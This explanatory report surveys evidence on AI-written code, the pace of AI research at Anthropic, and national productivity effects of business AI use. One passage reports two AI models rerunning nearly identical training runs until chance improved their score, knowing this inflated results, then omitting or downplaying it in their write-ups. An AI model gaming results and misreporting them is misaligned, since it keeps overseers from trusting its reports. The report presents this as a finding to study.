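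Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can check before merging it into the main program. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), the code-hosting site GitHub reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. The paper also cites the analytics company Faros AI, which studied data on 22,000 developers and compared the periods when their organisations used AI least and most. When AI use was highest, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, or more than five times as long, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. Other things may also have changed between the two periods, so the comparison cannot show that AI caused all of these increases.

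In public projects on GitHub, by contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones in every month studied. One reason may be that developers skip review more often for agents' work. In projects that merged some changes without review, developers merged 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human changes, the rates were about 8% to 14%. Developers seem to review agents' riskier changes more often. The share of projects that merged agents' work without reviewing any of it also fell steadily.

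A merged change may not do what its description promises. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents claimed to make software run faster, and the researchers reran 30 that developers had merged. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for delivering the improvement, 3 fell short of the claim, and 9 produced no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on untested inputs. Only 11% of all the fixes in the study came with a performance test or benchmark. Developers were much more likely to accept a fix from an agent with a good record in their project, but the content of the fix did not predict acceptance.

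*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes data from CircleCI, which sells tools for automated building and testing, on more than 22 million build and test runs in August 2026. The main versions of programs passed their tests more often than earlier in the year, when success rates had reached a five-year low, and teams repaired failures sooner. But most teams were not releasing software faster. On a typical day, there were 40% more test runs on unfinished features than in the first quarter, which suggests that developers were starting more work than they could finish.

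Other industry surveys also report delays after the code is written. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams feel pressure on code reviews and worry about reliability. In an annual survey by the software company Atlassian, described in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI.

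Models improved over that year, so worse tools cannot explain the fall. Developers may have begun to count the time they spend checking, or to compare AI with last year's AI instead of with working by hand. The survey also found that engineering leaders spend more time than developers managing and correcting AI output. A survey of developers alone would not count the leaders' time.

Some of the delay may be temporary. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises a May 2026 report from DORA, a research programme on software delivery. According to the report, productivity falls in the first one to three months after an organisation adopts AI, before output climbs. A company that measured its gains after six weeks could therefore conclude that AI had failed. But the report also warns that AI adds to the confusion in organisations that lack clear workflows and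 strong reviews, a problem that waiting will not fix.

The gain is easier to see when AI has to reproduce software that already exists. METR notes that agents working on their own can now complete some projects that would take a person days or weeks, and cites MirrorCode, a benchmark of such reproductions. The agent can compare its copy with the original program and correct mistakes without waiting for a person to judge each result. A company moving an old program to a new programming language has the same advantage. METR cautions that this kind of work may not represent software engineering in general. Reproducing a program can also be a Cadillac task. If customers notice no difference, the new version is worth only what the company gains from running and maintaining it, however many months the rewrite would once have taken.

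## AI research at Anthropic: more code and faster progress

Most companies benefit from AI-written code only after they release it. Anthropic can benefit sooner because much of its code helps to build the next Claude model. Its staff use Claude for this work, including some versions that the public cannot buy. Claude already writes nearly all of the company's code, so wider adoption could add little. Because the work leads to more capable models, Anthropic is a test of the feedback loop at the centre of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it.

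### Anthropic's internal figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software in May 2026, according to The State of AI. The share had been in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%. These percentages don't show who decided what the code should do or how many drafts a person rejected.

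Anthropic also measures code per person. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The multiple had been 2.5 in late 2025 and 5.8 in early 2026. A contributor is anyone who wrote code for the company in the previous twelve months, so employees who rarely program lower the average. In the October filing, Anthropic said that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures have different starting points, so they do not imply that output rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

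The third figure measures research more directly. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Outsiders cannot easily check those ratings.

### From code to research output

Researchers also have to decide what to test, run experiments and interpret the results. In a July 2026 note for METR, *Because 8 ≈ e²*, Thomas Kwa estimates how much more research Anthropic's staff could do with eight times the code. He uses a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas, is the one that governed the developer's ten hours in the previous section:

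research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the weight of code, which equals the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^a. With a weight of 0.2, that factor is about 1.5. Kwa uses 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and gets 2.8. Doubling research output takes four times as much code at a weight of 0.5 and 32 times as much at 0.2.

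The gain from a faster tool is smaller if code and other work are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, the other work limits output, as planning did for the developer. With a weight of 0.5 on coding, coding eight times faster multiplies research output by only 1.8, and even instant coding would just double it.

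But Anthropic reported how much code its staff produced, not how much faster they wrote each piece. If code and other work are complements, researchers will respond to a faster tool by spending less time coding. To produce eight times the code in less time, they must have become more than eight times faster at coding, and they can spend the saved hours on other work. Kwa found that these effects nearly cancel out. The table uses his formulas with a weight of 0.5. A lower elasticity of substitution means stronger complements.

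| Elasticity of substitution | Research output if coding is 8 times faster | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Research output if staff produce 8 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.78 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

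The figures in the last column nearly agree by coincidence, because eight is close to e² (about 7.4), where the effects cancel almost exactly. They diverge for larger increases. With 45 times the code, the same formulas give 3.7 times the research output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 12.2 times at an elasticity of 2. Anthropic's later, larger figure is therefore a worse guide to research output, unless someone establishes how well code substitutes for everything else.

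Lines of code may also be worth less than they used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold. Kwa's estimate of research output then falls to between 1.84 and 2.08, in a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code. Researchers may also be spending time on Cadillac tasks, or on coding they do because they enjoy it. However, Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, his estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

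Kwa's best guess is that coding agents multiply a researcher's output by about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's note described a different experience in product development, where ideas had become easier to test but good ideas came up about as often as before.

Progress should rise by less than researchers' output, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. Under this rule, researchers who get 2.83 times as much done would make progress only 1.77 times as fast, and they would need to get about 3.5 times as much done to double the pace. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

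### METR's measurement of the pace

METR then examined the pace of progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

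The main public evidence of faster progress is Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. These gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

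That spread exists because capability has no natural unit. Whether progress has doubled depends on how much harder one test is than another, which the data don't settle. The estimate also depends on which models are compared. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, while including unreleased models had the opposite effect. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone fit a single jump in early 2026, but the internal ones make a lasting change of pace look more likely.

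Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose answers software or another model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup had been 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, AI would have added 80 percentage points to it, and without AI the pace would still have risen 20%. If the pace rose only 30%, AI would have added 24 points. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. New methods can also change the trend. Epoch AI found in earlier data that models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as other models.

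Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It removed material that it said could help other developers move faster, including algorithmic progress estimates and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The public evidence alone supports some acceleration, but it is almost as consistent with a modest acceleration as with a doubling.

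### The threshold of two

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true factor might plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

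In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her conclusion may not hold, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR's comparison period may have been a slow one for Anthropic. In that case, progress could be twice that period's rate but less than twice the company's earlier best.

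### Twelve times faster at work

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls very little weight. Brinsa takes the gap between 12 and 2 as a sign that feeling more productive is different from building better models faster. Cotra thinks both numbers could be roughly right.

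In Cotra's argument, progress comes from training compute and from better methods that get more out of the same compute. Suppose that in a normal year training compute contributes two doublings and better methods three, for a total of five. To reach ten doublings with no extra growth in compute, methods must contribute eight, or 2.7 times as many as before. Researchers need both labour and experiments to find better methods. If the two have equal weight and the compute for experiments has not grown faster, labour must increase by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about 7. Cotra puts this figure at 4 to 9, then raises it to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

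This is consistent with the poll result but only weakly confirms it. In the same example, progress 1.3 times as fast would require 2.25 times the labour, and progress 3 times as fast would require almost 19 times the labour. METR considers both rates plausible, so nearly any answer from the staff would have fitted its range.

AI can greatly increase effective labour without doing research alone. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though staff see early signs that it soon might.

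### Inventing a method and choosing the next step

An experiment by Epoch AI supports the view that AI is still mainly an assistant. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. The target was to match the gain from a recent human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

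Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol's method, generously assessed, produced 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and at similar training times the legitimate part of its gain was only 15%. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Anyone using such work would have to check all of it, which takes up some of the time that AI saves.

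The training data for two newer models probably included descriptions of the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt. Neither matched the original, so carrying out ideas is part of the difficulty, as well as having them. However, this is only one task, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the human method was a success that its inventors chose to publish. Epoch AI did not test how often a human team with the same computing budget would have found anything as good.

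Choosing the next step in a project is a smaller task than inventing a method. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The two results are compatible. In Anthropic's test, Claude had to make one decision in a project already under way. In Epoch AI's test, models had to find an idea, make it work and report honestly on whether it did. The Next Web describes daily research as largely a chain of next-step decisions. If that is right, AI could speed up research before it can do well on Epoch AI's test.

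### Effects without public adoption

If AI can speed up its own development inside one company, some of its effects on society may come before hospitals, schools or offices adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, warns in its *Technical primer* (November 2026) that automated research could bring forward capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. AI could also advance faster than researchers can measure its risks and test safeguards.

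The public may also learn late how capable the newest systems are. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August risk report covers an unreleased system, Model 2, that scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Expectations about internal progress have already affected politics. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, citing AI's growing ability to build its successors.

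Sceptics reply that such a loop still has bottlenecks. An experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may wait weeks for a training run, and faster coding does not shorten that wait. The strength of this objection depends on how far better ideas can replace compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, a shortage of compute slows progress without stopping it, and Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year, which alone raises research inputs by a factor of 1.6. But compute limits the pace even in Anthropic's own scenario of full self-improvement, described by The Decoder.

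Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR was able to investigate.

The loop keeps accelerating only if better tools raise researchers' productivity faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each improvement makes researchers 40% more productive, but the next improvement takes 60% more work. Each step then takes 14% longer than the last (1.6 ÷ 1.4), so progress slows down even though AI helps more every time. If the two percentages are swapped, each step is about 12% shorter. No public data show which case applies to Anthropic. Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. But confident predictions of a slowdown have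 a poor record too. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Deployment is a firmer limit, but only on some effects. A model that doubles the pace of AI research still cannot sign a radiology report or get a drug through clinical trials. Cyberattacks face no comparable delay. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it is unclear how much faster AI is improving at other tasks. Deployment also helps fund the loop, because customers or investors have to pay for training runs. A company that kept its best models to itself for long would have to persuade investors to replace the missing customer revenue.

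## Business use of AI and national productivity

Most companies give AI a much smaller share of their work than Anthropic does. These companies matter more for national productivity than AI developers do, because AI developers employ very few people.

So far, businesses' use of AI has had little visible effect on national productivity. Many firms have adopted AI, but about nine in ten executives say it has not changed productivity at their own firm. Spending on data centres, by contrast, has raised some prices and added to GDP.

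### How many firms use AI

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates of the share of firms that use AI differ by more than a factor of ten across recent studies. Estimates differ even between surveys from the same few months. The table compares the paper's result with figures from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026), and *Major jump in tech adoption* (ISER), which describes a British Chambers of Commerce survey.

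| Respondents | Period | Share using AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | End of 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| US workers, about their own jobs | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, about their firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| UK businesses of all sizes, by telephone | January to April 2026 | 32% | Ingham |
| Small and medium-sized UK firms, online | January and February 2026 | About half | ISER |

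Question wording explains part of the disagreement. The 18% comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks whether a firm used AI in the previous two weeks, so a shop that last used a chatbot a month ago to write a job advert would count as a non-user. Mentioning particular uses in the question, such as writing text or making images, may also remind people of AI they had forgotten. The Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, so its figures are hard to compare over time. Before the change, adoption had grown by 68% in a year.

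Firm size matters even more, because most firms are small but many people work for large ones. Suppose a country has 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 1,000 workers each, and that 12 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI. Then only 20% of firms use AI, but they employ about three-quarters of workers. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, gives a similar range for the United States: about 20% in the Census survey and 58% to 78% in others. The staff attribute the difference to the surveys' wording, samples and weighting.

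In 2025, AI adoption in the UK ranged from 24% of firms with fewer than ten staff to 44% of those with 250 or more, according to *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

How a survey finds its respondents also affects the result. The British Chambers of Commerce heard from 668 businesses that chose to fill in an online form, and these are probably more comfortable with new technology than the average firm. The UK government tried to represent all businesses. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses, followed by 50 longer conversations.

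A year earlier, the government's survey had found 16% adoption, according to Technopolis, a consultancy that worked on it. Adoption therefore doubled between the two surveys.

The government also asks adopters whether AI has made them more productive. When adoption doubles between two surveys, at least half of the adopters in the second are new, so the average answer can get worse even if no business's experience does. Suppose adoption rises from 16% to 32% of businesses, and 60% of long-standing adopters report a gain but only 30% of new ones do. The share of adopters reporting a gain then falls from 60% to 45%, while the share of all businesses reporting one rises from 9.6% to 14.4%. The fall among adopters would be bad news only if long-standing adopters had also become less likely to report a gain.

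### How much they use it

In November 2026, economists told the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, that AI use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The surveys support that description. More than two-thirds of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* use AI in a typical week, but their average use is 1.5 hours a week. 金融界 reports that only about 10% of American workers used AI at work every day by early 2026.

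UK figures show the same pattern over time. The Office for National Statistics found that AI use among firms with ten or more staff had almost tripled since late 2023. It reached 35%, according to the law firm CMS, but adopters used an average of only 1.6 kinds of AI tool, up from 1.4, and just 10% of them used AI extensively. The share of extensive users is more informative than the number of tools, since a firm could do most of its work with a single chatbot.

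Firms also tend to use AI in only a few departments. US companies use it in areas such as IT, marketing, human resources and finance, and much less in research and development. That could limit its effect on growth, because a better battery or drug can help many firms, unlike a faster marketing department.

### What executives report and expect

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, and worked with central banks to persuade them to respond. They asked each executive what AI had done at their firm over the past three years and what they expected it to do over the next three. The researchers reasoned that an executive may know enough to predict AI's effects at one firm, even though nobody knows enough to predict them in every part of an economy. Averaging the answers gives a forecast for firms as a whole.

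Among executives surveyed in four countries, 89% reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. For the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. Producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people raises output per person by about 1.5%, close to the expected productivity gain, so roughly half of that gain would come from extra output and half from employing fewer people. American employees, asked the same question, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

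US executives were the most optimistic, expecting a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year.

Little of this gain can come from new adopters. Only 75% of executives expected their firms to use AI within three years, compared with 69% whose firms already did. The forecast therefore depends on firms using AI more heavily or getting more out of each hour of use.

The executives' reports about the past may miss small gains. The survey defines productivity as sales per employee, which also changes with prices, customers and competitors, so an executive whose firm gained half a percent from AI might reasonably answer "no effect". But the answers rule out large gains at most firms. Even if the remaining 11% of firms had all become 5% more productive, the average gain would be 0.55% over three years, too small to identify in national statistics.

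*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US firms in which executives said AI had raised productivity, mainly by helping them innovate or meet demand rather than cut costs. The measured gains were smaller than the ones executives perceived. Developers in METR's study similarly overestimated AI's benefit, believing it sped them up when it slowed them down.

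### Why data centres raise GDP first

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. A new data centre counts as investment while it is being built, whether or not anyone uses it.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, half of it on imported chips and other equipment and half on American construction and equipment. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $500 million, so US GDP rises by $500 million. If the company spends the same amount the next year, GDP stays at the higher level but does not grow further. Data centres therefore add to GDP growth only while spending on them is increasing.

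Building a data centre may barely change productivity, because the builders add to hours worked as well as to output. Productivity rises when, for example, an insurer uses the finished data centre to process the same claims in fewer hours.

Buying AI does not by itself raise national productivity either. If the insurer pays $10 million for an AI subscription, statisticians add the $10 million to the AI company's output and subtract it from the insurer's as a cost. If the insurer produces no more than before, the two cancel out.

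In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report a sharp rise in spending on data centre buildings and the equipment inside them. According to 金融界, companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new US data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. In the Federal Reserve paper's middle scenario, investment reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, over 2% of GDP. About half goes on imports, so the direct boost to US output is about half the amount invested.

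Some of these projects may open late or not at all. Data centres need land, water and a lot of electricity, and the wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), an earlier note by Federal Reserve economists, estimates how much the boom has contributed to growth. It combines spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade. These categories contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the net effect varied a lot between quarters because imports sometimes offset much of the investment. The estimate is rough because GDP statistics have no separate line for AI and the categories include ordinary office computers.

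The boom has also raised prices for people who may never use AI. Data centres compete with other buyers for memory chips and storage. US consumer prices for a category that includes computers and audio and video equipment rose almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3% a year for the previous three years. Software prices also rose, perhaps partly because companies charged for new AI features. Carollo and colleagues conclude that these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation.

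AI could eventually lower prices by making production cheaper. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook expects it to do so modestly within the next few years, according to *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026). The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that this effect is not yet evident.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think most of the causes predate the spread of generative AI. Soto and colleagues looked for a clearer sign by comparing industries. Productivity has grown faster in industries where AI can do more of the work, such as finance and information, but this was already true before generative AI. A widening gap between these industries and the rest would be better evidence of AI's effect.

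### Shallow use and the Solow paradox

Shallow use is the simplest explanation for the small national effect. If everyone used AI for 1.5 hours a week, as the executives do, and the same work would take 2.25 hours without it, each person would save 45 minutes, or 1.9% of a 40-hour week. Workers in the US survey described earlier reported similar savings, 2.2% of all work hours.

If all of those savings became extra output, they would still have added a noticeable amount to productivity growth, about 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If Carollo and colleagues are right that AI has contributed little, then either workers overestimate the time they save or much of that time does not turn into output. Someone who finishes a report an hour early, for example, may not spend that hour on more work.

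Economists had a similar puzzle with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", which became known as the Solow paradox. One explanation was that computers were still a small share of business equipment, so even very useful computers could not add much to national productivity.

US productivity growth then roughly doubled, from about 1.5% a year in the two decades before 1995 to about 3% in the decade after, before slowing again in the mid-2000s. Solow's observation was accurate in 1987, but extrapolating from it would have given a poor forecast for 1997, as would extrapolating from the later boom to 2010.

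### Slow reorganisation and electrification

Firms may need to change how they work before AI helps them much. The standard example is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David compared with computers in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts through the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners had to put machines near the shafts, and often had to run the whole system to use a few machines.

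At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work and switch them off separately. The new arrangement often required a new building, which few owners wanted until the old one wore out.

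American factories began to switch to electricity in the 1890s. According to Senate testimony by Rinehart (2026), electricity did not overtake steam until around 1920, and the transition took until the 1940s.

Many companies seem to be using AI as those owners used the big motor, to do an existing job slightly better. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), the workplace consultant Brian Elliott says that at almost every company, individual employees report gains but the company sees no results. AI has made it faster to write code, he says, but not to decide what to do with it. One executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved. Liability also slows change, since a bank may have to pay if an AI agent buys something a customer did not want.

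Coyle and colleagues found that, among UK firms, good management practices are more closely associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Firms were more likely to adopt AI if they set targets well or let more people make decisions about product development. These findings don't show which firms benefit from AI, and well-run firms may also differ from other firms in ways besides management.

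The comparison with electricity may exaggerate how long reorganisation will take, because a company can change its software and job descriptions without waiting for a building to wear out. But a company that puts up a new building has to decide where everything goes, while it can keep an inefficient approval process indefinitely.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make measured productivity fall before it rises. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a major technology spend time on training, new procedures and better data. This work is an investment because it helps the firm for years, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output.

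Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. One year, five of them redesign the firm's work around AI, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5%, which understates the firm's progress because it leaves out the value of the redesign. The next year the five return to their usual jobs, and the new system lets the 100 workers produce 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16%, from 0.95 units per worker to 1.10, which overstates progress because the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started.

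The J-curve is hard to confirm while it is happening, because a fall in productivity might also mean that the technology does not work. US productivity growth has been rising, so there is no obvious dip at present. AI could be holding growth down while something else raises it more, but that is hard to distinguish from AI having no effect.

### Gains missing from GDP

Other benefits may never appear in productivity figures. If AI lets an accountant charge $150 instead of $200 for the same tax return, revenue from that return falls by a quarter. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often estimate the output of services from revenue. Unless statisticians also record the price cut correctly, the accountant appears to have produced less.

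The value of free chatbots is a larger omission. The best current estimate of US consumer surplus from chatbots is the $172 billion a year described earlier. It is based on people's answers when offered different sums to give up chatbots for a month.

A simplified example shows how such answers become an average. Suppose 50% of users refuse $10, 30% refuse $100 and 12% refuse $500. Then 12% value chatbots at $500 or more, 18% at between $100 and $500, and 20% at between $10 and $100. Taking the lowest value in each range, the average is at least

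0.12 × $500 + 0.18 × $100 + 0.20 × $10 = $80 a month.

The 12% who refuse $500 account for $60 of the $80. Such an estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a small group of enthusiasts would really turn down $500, and researchers can find that out only by offering real money.

If the $172 billion is about right, counting it in GDP would not reveal a productivity boom. It equals about 0.55% of US GDP, which is roughly $31 trillion. Hardly anyone used chatbots before ChatGPT, so almost all of this value appeared in little more than three years. Counting it would have raised growth by about 0.17 percentage points a year. That would be a useful addition, but it is less than a quarter of the annual gain that US executives expect from AI in their own firms.

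### Small gains or too little time

AI may also have real but small effects on most work. Soto and colleagues point to bottlenecks like those in software delivery, and note that results from information jobs may not carry over to industries such as construction. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" outside the technology sector, noting that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at large US companies other than seven technology giants. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers through lower prices, in which case neither revenue nor profits would have to rise.

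It may be too early to expect more. Electricity took about three decades to overtake steam in American factories, and ChatGPT is four years old. AI agents that can work on a task for hours are even newer, so most firms have had little time to learn how to use them. This explanation is reasonable, but without a deadline for larger gains, it could be used to excuse any disappointing result.

These explanations can all be partly true, but each one makes a prediction that the others do not.

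| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Shallow use, as in one answer to the Solow paradox | Firms that use AI for many hours already gain, even if they keep their old organisation |
| Slow reorganisation, as with electricity | Among equally heavy users, firms that have redesigned their work gain much more, as do new firms with nothing to redesign |
| Productivity J-curve | Measured productivity falls at firms while they reorganise, then rises faster than their true productivity |
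| Gains missing from GDP | Users value AI more each year, but measured productivity never catches up |
| Small gains | Even heavy users with redesigned work gain little |
| Too little time | Firms that adopted AI early gain more than equally heavy users that adopted it later |

To test these predictions, researchers would need to follow the same firms for several years and record each firm's hours of AI use, spending on reorganisation and output. Survey data on whether firms use AI are not enough to tell any of the predictions apart.

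Shallow use and slow reorganisation are the explanations with the most support at present, because surveys in several countries find that firms use AI lightly, and companies describe in detail what makes reorganising hard. The same evidence would fit small gains, since firms have little reason to use a tool heavily or reorganise around it if it does not help them much. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* describes British firms in a way that fits either interpretation.

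The forecast in *Firm Data on AI* is that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% by around the end of 2028. If the rise is much smaller even though firms are using AI heavily, small gains from using it will be a more convincing explanation than shallow use. If executives are still using AI for 1.5 hours a week, a shortfall won't show much about what heavier use could do.

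## Entry-level jobs: conflicting evidence on who is affected

More than nine in ten executives say that AI has not changed employment at their firms, but it could still have a large effect on a small group. Economists have paid most attention to people in their early twenties who want to start an office career. Employers give beginners much of the routine writing, research and coding that chatbots do well, and not hiring a beginner is easier than dismissing an experienced employee.

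In several US datasets, employment of young people has fallen behind in the occupations where AI could do the most work. Economists disagree about whether AI caused this. If it did, AI may have taken over work that beginners used to do, or employers may have stopped hiring them because they expected AI to take it over.

### How exposure scores work

Most studies compare occupations with high and low "exposure" to AI. The most widely used exposure index, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, scores the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. According to an Anthropic report on the labour market, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, so a job with four equally important tasks that score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 has an exposure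 of 0.625. Researchers usually rank occupations by score and divide them into fifths.

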